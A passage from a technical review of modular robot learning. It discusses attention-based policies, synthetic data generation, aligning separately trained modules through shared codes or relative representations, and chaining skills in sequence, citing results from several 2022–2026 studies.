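Besides connecting the modules differently, the attention policy uses the descriptor to rescale its internal signals, which the chain does not do. A better arrangement of the same modules therefore may not explain the whole gain.

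Attention alone doesn't seem to be enough. Pham and colleagues also built networks that generate artificial recordings, and one of these networks cut the input into pieces of about 15 numbers regardless of what the numbers meant. It had as many pieces as their main design but performed worse than all the others, including a monolithic generator. The designer still has to divide the state by factor, as in the hand-designed chain.

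### Four rounds of artificial data

The main generator uses attention the same way the policy does. It has 11 vectors: four for the parts of the current state, four for the parts of the next state, and one each for the action, the reward and the end of the episode. Like a diffusion policy, it starts from noise, but it generates a whole time step of the requested task.

By combining its encoders in new ways, the generator can produce data for tasks absent from the recordings. Each round of the procedure has four steps:

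1. Train the generator on all the data collected so far.
2. Generate a million time steps for each unsolved task.
3. Train a separate policy on each task's artificial data, and try it out in the simulator.
4. If a policy succeeds in more than 80% of attempts, add its artificial data to the training set. If no policy does, lower the threshold by 10 percentage points.

At first, the resulting policies did slightly worse than the attention policy trained directly on the recordings. After four rounds, their average success on the test tasks rose by 22 percentage points to 55%. The other three generators, which lacked either the division by factor or the separate encoders for each element, gained 15 to 17 points.

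Most of the improvement came on tasks that had some success in the first round, so the procedure seems better at refining behavior that partly works than at finding behavior for tasks it fails completely. But even poor artificial data can be a useful starting point. Pham and colleagues picked two tasks whose artificial data had produced policies with success rates of only 8% and 12%. Reinforcement learning that started from this data reached 80% to 100% within 500,000 steps of practice, while learning from scratch had no success after 5 million.

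The final 55% isn't strictly zero-shot because the method uses trial runs on the held-out tasks, and these runs may also inflate the result. No policy learns directly from them, but Pham and colleagues keep the best policy for each task, and selecting the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate success. If a policy that truly succeeds half the time is tested ten times, with ten attempts per test, its best score will average about 74%. But the average success in each round also rose, so selection doesn't explain the whole improvement.

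Pham and colleagues may have used more testing than the 20,000 time steps per task they count. That figure corresponds to ten attempts in each of the four rounds, but they also describe ten attempts after every 5,000 updates, and training a policy takes 50,000 updates. Counting all of these attempts would give 200,000 steps, even with only one training run per round, which is more than the 100,000 steps they allowed the ordinary reinforcement learning method in their comparison.

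The method also takes a lot of computing. The first round took about 29 hours on a shared cluster, compared with about four for the monolithic generator.

### Which inputs the generator relies on

To find out what connections the generator had learned, Pham and colleagues fed it random numbers, set the vector from one encoder at a time to zero, and measured how much each output changed. They averaged the changes over many random inputs and all 14 training tasks.

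Each output depended most on its own input. For example, masking the object had the largest effect on the predicted object. Among the other connections, those from the robot input stood out, because masking that input changed several outputs considerably, most of all the reward. The action had little effect on the predicted reward, which is correct because CompoSuite calculates rewards from the state alone.

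The attention weights showed a similar pattern. For every part of the state, the robot received the most weight, followed by the goal, the object and the obstacle, and this order stayed the same in all four rounds. In the hand-designed chain, the robot module comes last, so the other modules receive no information from it.

The masking test examined the generator, not the policy that beat the chain, so it does not show that the chain has the wrong order. Pham and colleagues suggest that generating data may need different connections from choosing actions. A generator has to predict where the arm and the object will be next, and both depend heavily on the arm's current position. The robot's part of the state also contains more numbers than any other, so masking it removes more information. And setting a vector to zero gives the network an input it has probably never received, which can disturb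 the outputs for the same reason that a swapped module can.

All these tasks also used the IIWA arm, so the generator had to combine its robot encoder with new sets of objects, obstacles and objectives, but never had to swap in the encoder for a different arm. Pham and colleagues repeated the data generation with 56 training tasks drawn from the full set of 256, which includes all four arms, and their design again did better than the monolithic generator. They did not repeat the comparison between the attention policy and the hand-designed chain, so it is unknown whether learned connections also help with new arms, which were the hardest elements to transfer in CompoSuite.

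Letting all the parts exchange information with each other does not always help. GraphPoint, for example, did worse on held-out combinations when Luo and Wang connected the gripper directly to the target. Attention could learn to ignore such a connection, but the training tasks may provide little training signal for this.

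## Can modules trained apart be joined through a learned interface?

Routers and attention layers learn to connect modules from data that passes through both ends of the connection, and modules trained in isolation have no such data. Each module may contain what a new task needs, but the assembled policy can still fail because the modules encode the same information differently, as in the driving policies of Ricciardi and colleagues. Skills that run in turns largely avoid this problem because each skill affects the next only through the physical state of the world.

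Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) plotted the mismatch in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They repeatedly trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits. It compressed each image to two numbers, which they could plot as a point. Every run arranged the digits in nearly the same pattern, with similar distances between them, but rotated or mirrored. Nothing in the training favors one orientation, so it depends on chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

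In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the vectors that task modules pass to robot modules, even when two training runs used the same robot and task.

### Flipping and reordering a code

Suppose that two robots each have an encoder, which turns a joint command into two numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a joint command. Robot A's code gives the tool's movement in centimeters to the right, then centimeters up. Robot B's code gives centimeters down, then centimeters to the right. Both robots have to move their tools 3 cm to the right and 1 cm up:

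| Encoder | Code | Decoder | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | A | 3 cm right, 1 cm up |
| B | (−1, 3) | B | 3 cm right, 1 cm up |
| A | (3, 1) | B | 1 cm right, 3 cm down |
| B | (−1, 3) | A | 1 cm left, 3 cm up |

Each robot reproduces its own movements perfectly, so the problem causes no training error in either one and appears only when one robot's decoder receives the other's code.

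Li and colleagues state this as a general argument. Let P_b be a signed permutation for robot b, which reorders the numbers in a code and flips some of their signs. If the encoder applies P_b and the decoder D_b first undoes it, the robot's own commands stay the same. But when robot b's decoder receives a code z from another robot s, it computes:

D_b(P_bᵀ P_s z)

P_bᵀ undoes P_b, so the two matrices cancel only if both robots use the same permutation. The training penalty that keeps codes close to a standard bell curve around zero doesn't make the robots use the same permutation, because (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are equally far from zero. A two-number code has 8 signed permutations, and the 32-number code that Li and colleagues use has about 10⁴⁵.

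The training objective allows the robots to end up with different codes but doesn't require it. In Li and colleagues' design, all robots share most of one encoder, which could push them towards a common code. But when each decoder trained only on its own robot's commands, decoding another robot's actions still put the tool 302 mm from where it should have been.

### Tool poses as a common reference

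Li and colleagues fix the code by using the robots' geometry. Forward kinematics is the calculation that turns an arm's joint angles into the position and orientation of its tool. With the arm's installation and the tool's calibration also known, the results for different robots can be expressed in one frame of reference. One training step then works like this:

1. Take a joint command from one robot's demonstration, and calculate the tool's position, orientation and gripper opening.
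2. Encode the command as 32 numbers.
3. Decode the numbers with the same robot's decoder, and penalize any difference from the original command.
4. Decode the same numbers with another robot's decoder, calculate where that robot's tool would be, and penalize any difference from the tool pose in step 1.

In the two-number example, step 4 would penalize robot B's decoder for moving the tool down. This step needs no demonstration of the task by the second robot, only a pose that the robot can reach. Li and colleagues search beforehand for joint angles that produce the pose and skip it if they find none. Step 3 still matters for arms that can hold the same tool pose in several postures, because it keeps each decoder close to the postures in its own robot's demonstrations.

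Li and colleagues found that step 4 reduced the average error on another robot from 302 mm to 4.4 mm, measured on held-out actions that the other robot could reach. Each robot reconstructed its own commands accurately with or without step 4.

These decoders learned together from the pooled data of all robots, but the training included no demonstrations of the tested robot–task pairs.

### Success on missing pairs

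A small error in decoding doesn't guarantee that a policy can complete a task. Li and colleagues therefore trained policies to predict the shared code and tested them on missing pairs. They used two simulators, RoboTwin and ManiSkill3, and three pretrained networks. Two of these, OpenWAM and FastWAM, also learn from predicting video. The table compares policies that output joint commands with policies that use the full method, in percent of attempts over 1,000 episodes per task:

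| Simulator and network | Joint commands, familiar pairs | Joint commands, missing pairs | Shared code, familiar pairs | Shared code, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 97.1 | 17.0 | 97.4 | 33.6 |
| RoboTwin, OpenWAM | 75.3 | 34.8 | 78.7 | 46.5 |
| RoboTwin, FastWAM | 82.9 | 9.7 | 84.0 | 29.8 |
| ManiSkill3, π0.5 | 82.8 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 35.9 |
| ManiSkill3, OpenWAM | 80.4 | 11.6 | 81.3 | 43.5 |
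| ManiSkill3, FastWAM | 78.9 | 5.4 | 80.1 | 28.6 |

Success on missing pairs rose by 12 to 33 percentage points in all six cases, while success on familiar pairs hardly changed. The improvement therefore doesn't come from learning the familiar pairs better.

Li and colleagues compared versions of the method in RoboTwin, with the same data and amount of training, to find out which part was responsible. They also tested a policy that predicts tool poses directly, without a learned code. A numerical solver then finds the joint angles for each pose (inverse kinematics).

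| Version | OpenWAM, familiar | OpenWAM, missing | FastWAM, familiar | FastWAM, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code trained on each robot's own commands | 76.3 | 33.4 | 83.9 | 17.7 |
| Code also trained on other robots' tool poses | 80.1 | 42.9 | 84.4 | 26.3 |
| The same, with a tool-pose loss for the policy too | 78.7 | 46.5 | 84.0 | 29.8 |
| Tool poses predicted directly, with a solver | 75.8 | 41.5 | 83.1 | 25.2 |

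Adding step 4 raised success on missing pairs by about 9 points with both networks. In a separate comparison, it raised success by 19, 16 and 11 points in three training runs, so the benefit doesn't depend on a single run. The extra loss during policy training added about 3.5 points, but Li and colleagues note that this gain varied between checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training).

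The last row shows that most of the improvement doesn't require a learned code. Predicting tool poses directly was 7 to 8 points better than using a code without step 4, and only 1 to 1.4 points worse than using a code with it. Those differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. But the full method leads by about 5 points. The learned decoders also need no solver, so they produced commands 1.7 times as fast in a separate timing test.

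Policies with the full method still fail far more often on missing pairs than on familiar ones. An error of 4.4 mm seems too small to explain π0.5's drop from 97.4% to 33.6%. The policy also chooses its actions from camera images, and it was never trained on images of this robot doing this task. *Cloak* (2026) argues that the difference in appearance between robots is the decisive factor in transfer, even when their actions share a format.

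### Matching similarities instead of coordinates

*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026) reports another test on missing pairs in RoboTwin. Two dual-arm robots each demonstrated three tasks, 50 times per task. Each robot was then tested on the other's tasks.

The interface is a vector, called a latent action, learned from video. One network compresses the change between two frames into this vector, and another network uses the vector to predict the later frame. The policy learns to output latent actions, and a decoder for each robot turns these into joint commands.

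An additional loss penalizes mismatches between the cosine similarity of two latent actions and the similarity of the robot movements they represent. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. No latent action has a prescribed value, so all of them can still be rotated together, as long as the rotation is the same for both robots.

In the two-number example, the codes (3, 1) and (−1, 3) stand for the same movement, so their similarity should be 1, but it is 0 because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The loss can reflect this mismatch only if it compares movements across robots, since flipping signs and reordering numbers in one robot's code leaves all similarities within that code unchanged.

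| What the policy predicts | Success on exchanged tasks |
|---|---|
| Joint commands | 24.0% |
| Tool movements | 26.0% |
| Latent actions from video alone | 36.0% |
| Latent actions, similarity of joint movements within each robot | 46.0% |
| Latent actions, similarity of tool movements within each robot | 53.0% |
| Latent actions, similarity of tool movements within and across robots | 61.3% |

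Comparing movements across robots helped, as the example suggests, but so did comparing them within each robot. Flipped or reordered codes are therefore only part of the problem. The best version succeeded in 69.3% of attempts at tasks the same robot had demonstrated, so its success rate was only slightly lower when the robots exchanged tasks.

Predicting tool poses directly worked well for Li and colleagues, but predicting tool movements barely helped Alvarez and colleagues, who used small changes in tool position instead of complete poses in a shared frame. Their policy also did worse on each robot's own tasks, succeeding 41.0% of the time compared with 53.7% for joint commands, so the trouble may lie in learning or executing these commands at all. Relative to that success, the policy transferred better, keeping 63% of it compared with 45% for joint commands.

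Adding wrist-camera images raised success on each robot's own tasks to 71.3% but lowered it on exchanged tasks from 61.3% to 46.0%. This fits the argument in *Cloak*, but Alvarez and colleagues point out that the result alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Describing an image by its similarity to others

Similarities between inputs can also align modules when no robot geometry is available. Moschella and colleagues choose a set of examples, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. They call this list of similarities a relative representation.

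Suppose an encoder gives an image the code (3, 4) and two anchors the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The image's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second encoder, trained separately, produces the same codes rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length. The image's code is now (−8, 6) and the anchors' codes are (0, 2) and (−2, 0), but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8. A network trained on these similarities can therefore work with either encoder.

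The method assumes that training runs preserve the angles between codes. If the second encoder had only doubled the first number, the image would be (6, 4), the anchors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarities 0.83 and 0.55. Shifting all codes by a constant also changes the angles, though a normalization layer can correct for this. Because cosine similarity ignores length, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative representation.

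Moschella and colleagues connected encoders and decoders from separate training runs of an autoencoder and tested them on four image datasets. The average reconstruction error was 101 for these mixed pairs, compared with 1.6 for pairs from the same run. Using relative representations reduced the error for mixed pairs to 8.2, but increased it to 2.8 for pairs from the same run.

The encoders can process different kinds of input if matching anchors are available. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews and connected it to encoders for other languages, using translated reviews as anchors. The classifier scored 83 on Spanish reviews and 66 on Japanese, compared with 90 on English, on a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall.

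### Matching anchors from a simulator

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset from which to choose anchors, so Ricciardi and colleagues obtained matching images either by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game with the same random seed or by recoloring the images. Replaying works only if the same actions always lead to the same states.

The anchors' codes also change whenever training updates the encoder, which changes the meaning of the controller's inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which includes this work, calls the anchors a moving target. Ricciardi and colleagues use a moving average of the anchors' codes to keep them more stable.

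The translation step in their later method, semantic alignment, also depends on matching images. For a code of d numbers, d + 1 suitable pairs are enough to determine the translation if the match is exact. More pairs help average out errors. Semantic alignment works on already trained policies, whereas a relative representation requires controllers trained on similarities.

Both methods did much better in CarRacing than connecting modules directly. In these examples, the encoder and controller come from different policies, and the controllers trained on green grass:

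| Encoder trained with | Controller trained for | Connected directly | Relative representation | Semantic alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red grass | Standard driving | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Blue grass | Reordered controls | 138 | 804 | 832 |
| Red grass | Slow driving | 83 | 476 | 824 |
| Distant camera | Standard driving | 152 | 527 | 714 |

Relative representations did poorly on slow driving, but part of the drop in score occurred before any modules were exchanged. Complete policies scored 996 on this task with ordinary codes and 624 with relative ones.

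Recombination also saves training time. With four visual styles and four driving tasks, training a separate policy for each of the 16 combinations would take 52 hours. Training four policies that together cover every style and task takes 13 hours.

The results were worse in games that require precision. A car can recover from a small steering error, but a missed ball in Pong immediately gives the opponent a point. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and complete policies with relative representations scored about 21. After Ricciardi and colleagues exchanged parts between these policies, the average scores ranged from −7 to 8, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points, so some of the recombined policies did well while others lost badly.

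In LunarLander, complete policies scored about 200 under normal gravity, while policies assembled with semantic alignment scored between 8 and 52. When the controller had trained under lower gravity, the assembled policies scored −242 and −204, not much better than the −276 and −271 without translation. Translated codes for matching images still had average cosine similarities of at least 0.92, so a close match between codes does not guarantee that the policy will work.

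### Stitching robot arms and cameras

Jian and colleagues applied relative representations to Devin and colleagues' design, which has one module for the task and one for the robot. The task modules take object positions and velocities instead of images, so the researchers could give any task module the same anchor states without replaying actions. To choose the anchors, they collected states from preliminary policies, grouped them into 128 clusters and used the state nearest each cluster's center.

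They tested eight new combinations of simulated arms and tasks, each assembled from two separately trained policies. These are the average success rates without further training:

| Design | Three easier combinations | Five harder combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with relative representations | 22.6% | 6.8% |
| The same modules without them | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| Modules with dropout and a narrow interface | 10.5% | 6.3% |
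| Ordinary networks cut in two | 8.1% | 5.6% |

Even the low scores overstate how well the robots performed. On one combination, the ordinary network succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without touching the object, presumably because the object sometimes started close enough to its goal to count as a success. Alignment clearly helped with the easier combinations, but it did not change the success rate when both the robot and the task differed greatly from those in training.

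On a real arm, the policy with relative representations pushed a cube to its goal in 8 of 20 attempts, while the same design without them never succeeded. The two robots in that test were the same arm with and without one joint locked, so they differed much less than two models of arm would. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment is imperfect and that the assembled policies need some further training.

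The same group had more success with cameras. In *Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2024), each policy learns from 200 demonstrations and has a separate encoder for each of its two cameras. The researchers replaced one encoder with one from a policy trained with a different view, or with blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images. To obtain matching anchors, they replayed the demonstrations with the other camera setup. They also penalized correlations between the numbers in each code to encourage each number to carry separate information.

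All policies succeeded in every attempt with their own cameras. The average success rates over seven kinds of camera change were:

| Task | Old encoder kept | New encoder, no alignment | New encoder, anchors | New encoder, anchors and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 70.6% | 33.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Lift a cube | 45.8% | 18.9% | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Move a can | 38.4% | 12.4% | 54.2% | 76.2% |
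| Stack cubes | 27.2% | 7.4% | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Open a door | 26.5% | 3.6% | 26.9% | 60.1% |

Without alignment, switching to the encoder trained for the current camera gave worse results in all five tasks than keeping one trained for another camera, which at least produces a code that the rest of the policy can use. Anchors alone were enough for pushing and lifting. In the harder tasks, much of the improvement came from the penalty, so correcting for rotations doesn't solve the whole problem.

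These tests are easier than exchanging robots in one respect, because the arm and the task stay the same and the new encoder has to provide much the same information as the old one. In a robot exchange, a new task module may have to send instructions that the robot module has never received in any code.

### What the modules need in common

None of these methods joins modules that have nothing in common. Each supplies some shared reference, and the choice of reference determines who can use the method:

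| Method | Needed beforehand | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | Matching anchors for all encoders | Controllers that use similarities |
| Semantic alignment | Matching observations for the two encoders | Nothing beyond the existing policies |
| Shared code of Li and colleagues | Geometry and calibration of all robots | Encoder and decoders together, then the policy |
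| Tool poses with a solver | An agreed pose format and the executing robot's geometry | The policy |

Using anchors requires few assumptions about what a code means, but someone has to find corresponding situations. This is easy when an engineer can recolor a game or replay a simulation, but in the real world, repeating the same actions may not lead to the same states. Anchors also have to cover the situations that matter, since a translation fitted to ordinary driving may be wrong when the car skids.

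Aligning modules through robot geometry doesn't require matching observations, and manufacturers usually know the geometry precisely. But it aligns only the part of a policy that controls movement. Two arms can reach the same tool pose while one hits a shelf with its elbow, and Li and colleagues leave collisions and successful contact to be tested during execution. Matching tool poses also doesn't align how two cameras represent the same cup.

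In autonomous driving, training labels can serve as another kind of shared reference for images. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces a car's perception network while leaving its driving policy unchanged. The old and new networks both learn from the same type of labels, such as maps of the road seen from above, which encourages them to represent similar information. A small translation layer then connects the new network to the old policy. In the hardest test, the new network had trained on real driving data and the policy in a simulator. The assembled system kept over 91% of the original driving score, and fitting the layer took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 for retraining. The layer in that test still had to be trained on labeled data.

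Some recent robot systems combine several references. For camera input, *UniLatent* (2026) trains an encoder for one robot's images to match a frozen encoder's output on paired images of another robot. For movement, its policy outputs tool poses, which are a physical quantity.

*KITE* (2026) uses a shared code for the intended contact between a robot's hand and an object. Its decoders learn from data generated from models of the hands. To add a new hand, the researchers froze the encoder and policy and retrained the decoders for 10 hours on one graphics card, with no demonstrations by that hand. Like the perception modules that Luketina and colleagues added to a trained controller, the new decoder learns to fit an existing interface, but it learns from the hand's geometry instead of from practice.

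*DexLatentWorld* (2026) tests whether a shared code still depends on the robot it came from. Its latent actions describe hand movements, and a network uses them to predict how another hand would move. Prediction errors across hands were broadly similar to those within the same hand, even for three hands absent from the network's training. A classifier correctly identified the original hand from the latent action 26.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% from features of the hand's shape and position. Chance accuracy for the 11 hands was 9.1%, so the code still contained some information about which hand had produced it.

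## Can separately trained skills be run in sequence or blended?

Skills that run in sequence need no shared code, because each affects the next only by changing the physical state of the robot and its surroundings. Two laboratories could therefore train them separately, with different networks and learning methods, as long as both skills control the same robot.

The weak point of a sequence is the hand-off, where one skill may stop in a state from which the next can't continue. Suppose a grasping skill successfully grasps a pan in 90% of attempts. The next skill, lifting, was trained only with pans held by the handle. It succeeds 90% of the time with those but only 10% of the time with pans held by the rim. If 40% of the successful grasps are at the rim, the pair will succeed in 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 52% of attempts, rather than the 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% expected from testing each skill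 separately.

Qin and colleagues describe some earlier remedies. During training, T-STAR adjusts where each skill stops so that the next skill can start from there. This gives up some of the independence that made sequences attractive. Sequential Dexterity and Value-Informed Skill Chaining estimate whether the next skill can succeed from the current state and use that estimate to decide when to switch.

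### Sixteen modules for one task

Qin and colleagues measured what happens to a sequence when a developer retrains one of its skills. In their main task, two simulated robot arms fit a peg into a hole. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the module for each phase (reach, grasp, lift and place). The versions, labeled A to D here, differ only in their random training seed.

They first let each module control the robot for an entire attempt and recorded how often it completed the whole task. These are the success rates over 100 attempts:

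| Module | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5% | 3% | 27% | 88% |
| Grasp | 2% | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Lift | 6% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Place | 32% | 27% | 2% | 22% |

Run D's reach module succeeded 88% of the time, and none of the other 15 modules exceeded 32%.

For the swap test, Qin and colleagues assembled a policy from the four modules of one run and replaced some of them with modules from another run. Every version faced the same 100 starting states. The next table shows the success rates when they replaced only the reach module:

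| Other three modules | Reach from A | Reach from B | Reach from C | Reach from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 16% | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| From B | 29% | 19% | 48% | 74% |
| From C | 8% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| From D | 17% | 12% | 40% | 71% |

Qin and colleagues also tested all 16 mixtures of modules from runs A and D. With D's reach module, success was at least 68% whichever modules followed it. Those eight mixtures averaged 70.5%, compared with 18.1% for the eight with A's reach module.

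The average effect of all reach swaps was close to zero because the gains from adding D's module canceled out the losses from removing it. Reporting only the average would have hidden the effect. In the other phases, average success with the best and worst versions of a module differed by only 8 to 16 points, compared with 61.5 points for reach.

Small differences in these tables mean little. Run B's own four modules were tested together, unchanged, in all four phases and scored 19%, 36%, 37% and 28%. The effect of D's reach module is well outside this range.

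The result's implications for specialized skills are less clear. D's reach module completed the whole task more often when it kept control than in any of the sequences in the table, so it is closer to a complete policy than to a skill that only reaches. The experiment shows that one strong controller can make up for weak ones in a sequence, but not that four specialists can work well together.

### Predicting a sequence from its parts

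The runs differ in many ways, so D's reach module might help for some reason other than its stand-alone quality. To vary the quality directly, Qin and colleagues blended the weights of two reach modules:

blended weights = (1 − α) × weights from A, B or C + α × weights from D

They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 33 controllers. They tested each one alone and then in a sequence with the other three modules from A, B or C. Each controller's success rate alone and its success rate in the sequence had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

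Many of the blends near the middle failed completely, both alone and in sequence. Part of the high correlation therefore comes from the contrast between working and failed controllers. Neighboring blends are also not independent tests. But no training run produced the intermediate blends, so which run a controller came from can't be the only explanation for the correlation.

The range of states in which D's reach module stops doesn't explain why it helps. Qin and colleagues recorded where each reach module stopped. A wide range might let the next module start from a familiar state more often, but the spread of D's end states was 30% smaller than the average of the other three. A narrow range doesn't explain the success either, because run C's end states were even more concentrated. D's module may still hand off better by stopping in states that are easier for the grasp module to continue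 from, but the study did not measure how well the grasp module performs from each state.

If a module's stand-alone quality predicts its success in a sequence, testing modules alone can greatly reduce the number of tests. Four versions of each of four modules make 256 possible sequences but need only 16 stand-alone tests. Qin and colleagues checked how well stand-alone tests predict success on 48 possible replacements of a single module, counting a replacement as good if it raised the sequence's success rate. The tests led to the right decision about whether to make the replacement in 75% of cases.

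Retesting the whole sequence was also right in 75% of cases, because the rule for accepting a replacement allowed drops of up to 5 points. The best method retested the sequence only when the old and new modules' stand-alone scores were less than 10 points apart. It was right in 81% of cases and needed half as many retests.

### When a better module makes no difference

A second task was to open a door. Run A's grasp module did this alone in 73% of attempts, while the other grasp modules did so in at most 3%. The policy made of run B's modules failed every time, but it succeeded in 83% of 30 attempts when its grasp module was replaced with run A's.

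Run C's place module succeeded in 80% of attempts on its own. When Qin and colleagues put it into the same failing policy, the success rate stayed at zero. The place module runs last, and the earlier modules never brought the robot to a state from which the place module could finish the task. They conclude that a module's stand-alone quality predicts the outcome only if the module is on the critical path, meaning that its phase decides whether the rest of the sequence can succeed.

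The evidence for this condition comes from one door policy. Of the three others, two succeeded at least 90% of the time with any grasp module. The third's success rate varied between 37% and 53%, with no clear relation to the quality of the grasp module.

The effect also disappears when all modules are equally good. In a simple picking task, all 16 modules succeeded on every attempt, so there was no stronger one to swap in. In four other tasks, no module ever succeeded alone. Qin and colleagues could therefore observe the effect in only two of their seven tasks.

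### New sequences of known skills

These swaps kept the order of the phases fixed. An unseen task may need familiar skills in a new order, which a person or a program has to work out. Three systems attempt such tasks: *DeCo* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025), *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and PACTS, from *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026).

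| System | What learns the skills | What the skills get from outside | What training leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo | One network for 10 short tasks | Order from a vision-language model, paths between skills from a motion planner | 12 longer tasks |
| LiLo-VLA | One network for all single skills | Order given in advance, movement to each object from a motion planner | New orders, and sequences of 9 to 16 skills |
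| PACTS | A separate network for each skill | Order from a symbolic planner with hand-written rules | New sequences for parts of a longer task |

Only PACTS uses separately trained networks. The skills in DeCo and LiLo-VLA share weights, but each training example contains only one skill, so the networks aren't trained on moving from one skill to the next.

### DeCo

Chen and colleagues divide longer demonstrations into short tasks based on when the gripper opens and closes. Each short task, such as opening a drawer or putting an object into it, starts with the gripper open, continues as it closes, and ends when it opens again. At test time, the vision-language model GPT-4o receives an instruction, camera images and the list of short tasks, and returns a sequence of tasks to perform. The robot moves on to the next skill when the gripper reaches the final pose stored for the current one.

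The robot's pose at the end of one skill may be far from where the next skill normally starts. An ordinary motion planner can find a collision-free path, but it may pass through positions where the next skill performs poorly. DeCo therefore predicts the next skill's starting pose, builds a map of the obstacles and places six intermediate poses between the two skills. Success dropped considerably when Chen and colleagues removed these poses. In one failed attempt, the gripper hit a drawer on its way to the next object.

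They tested DeCo with three existing robot policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations per short task:

| Policy | Short tasks, with DeCo | Long tasks, without DeCo | Long tasks, with DeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 86.8% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| ARP | 91.7% | 0.1% | 58.1% |
| 3DDA | 96.0% | 0.0% | 21.5% |

The policies without DeCo received only the instruction for the whole task, which they had never learned to interpret, so much of the improvement may come from having a plan at all.

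For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues trained RVT-2 on six of the 12 long tasks and tested it on the other six, where it succeeded 30.0% of the time. RVT-2 with DeCo, trained only on short tasks, succeeded 83.9% of the time on the same six.

The ranking of the three policies on short tasks is reversed on long ones, so stand-alone success does not always predict success in sequence, at least when comparing different kinds of network. According to Chen and colleagues, 3DDA and ARP had trouble processing the unfamiliar scenes that arise partway through some long tasks, even when DeCo chose the right skills.

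On a real robot, RVT-2 was trained on six short tasks and tested on nine long ones. It succeeded in 53.3% of attempts with DeCo and never without it. However, DeCo can't replan, so when someone moved the target object during an attempt, the gripper missed its final pose and the robot stopped.

### LiLo-VLA

LiLo-VLA avoids most of the hand-off problem by resetting the robot's position before every skill. A motion planner moves the gripper to a fixed position relative to the next object, with the gripper facing down, and then the learned policy takes over. The policy therefore starts from nearly the same place relative to the object, wherever the previous skill stopped. During training, Yang and colleagues also shift the starting pose at random so the policy can handle small planner errors.

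The policy uses only images from the robot's wrist camera, with black rectangles covering irrelevant objects. Like the scene graphs of Qi and colleagues, this makes a new scene look more like the training scenes.

After each skill, the system checks whether it worked, and if not, the robot returns to the starting position and tries again. If the robot should have been holding an object, the system treats the object as dropped and returns to the last picking skill. Retries can greatly improve the success rate of long sequences. If each skill succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of 16 skills succeeds in 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of attempts. One independent retry per skill raises the rate to 0.9975¹⁶ = 96%.

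The simulated tests cover nine scenes, each with skills in two or three different orders. The last column averages over scenes:

| System | Original order | New order | 9 to 16 skills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLo-VLA | 78% | 85% | 44% | 69% |
| Without covering irrelevant objects | 67% | 77% | 0% | 48% |
| Without retries | 2% | 23% | 0% | 8% |
| Without the motion planner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
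| π0.5 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a large pretrained robot policy like π0.5. For the first two columns, both policies were trained on complete demonstrations in the original order. π0.5 learned these well, but it often followed the original order even when the instructions named a new one. For the longest tasks, both policies were trained on single skills and given instructions one skill at a time, and neither completed a sequence.

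LiLo-VLA had advantages that these two policies lacked, including the motion planner, the retries and exact object positions from the simulator, so the comparison is between whole systems. Yang and colleagues gave the exact positions to the version without a motion planner, and it still failed every time. The policy had practiced only near the objects and could not cross the workspace by itself.

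Without retries, success fell from 69% to 8%, which shows how unreliable single attempts at a skill were. Recovering from failed attempts did more to make the long sequences possible than smooth transitions between skills.

On a real robot, LiLo-VLA with π0.5 as the learned policy completed 85% of attempts at eight tasks, with five attempts per task. It completed an eight-skill task with the skills in a new order 60% of the time. A person judged whether each skill had worked, so these experiments did not test automatic recovery.

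### PACTS

Quartey and colleagues train a separate diffusion policy for each skill. Each policy predicts the robot's movements and which simple statements about the world, such as "the door is open," will be true over the next few steps. A person specifies which statements must be true before each skill and which will be true after it. A standard planning program uses these rules to find a sequence of skills that leads to the goal.

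The predictions also help the system detect failures. In one simulated run, the robot had to open a barrier and then push a block into position. When something closed the barrier during the push, the predicted statements changed, and the planner called the opening skill again. Quartey and colleagues took demonstrations of packing four cubes and divided them into separate skills, one per cube. A real robot could then pack only the cubes a user asked for.

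Quartey and colleagues present these as demonstrations and give no success rates for the assembled sequences. The scores they report are for single policies trained on whole tasks. So although PACTS comes closest to training skills in true isolation, it provides the weakest evidence of how often that works.

Statements like "the door is open" also describe a hand-off between skills only roughly, because they can be true while the gripper is somewhere the next skill has never started from. Qin and colleagues similarly point out that two versions of a module can have the same formal description and produce very different results when run in a sequence.

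### Choosing the right sequence

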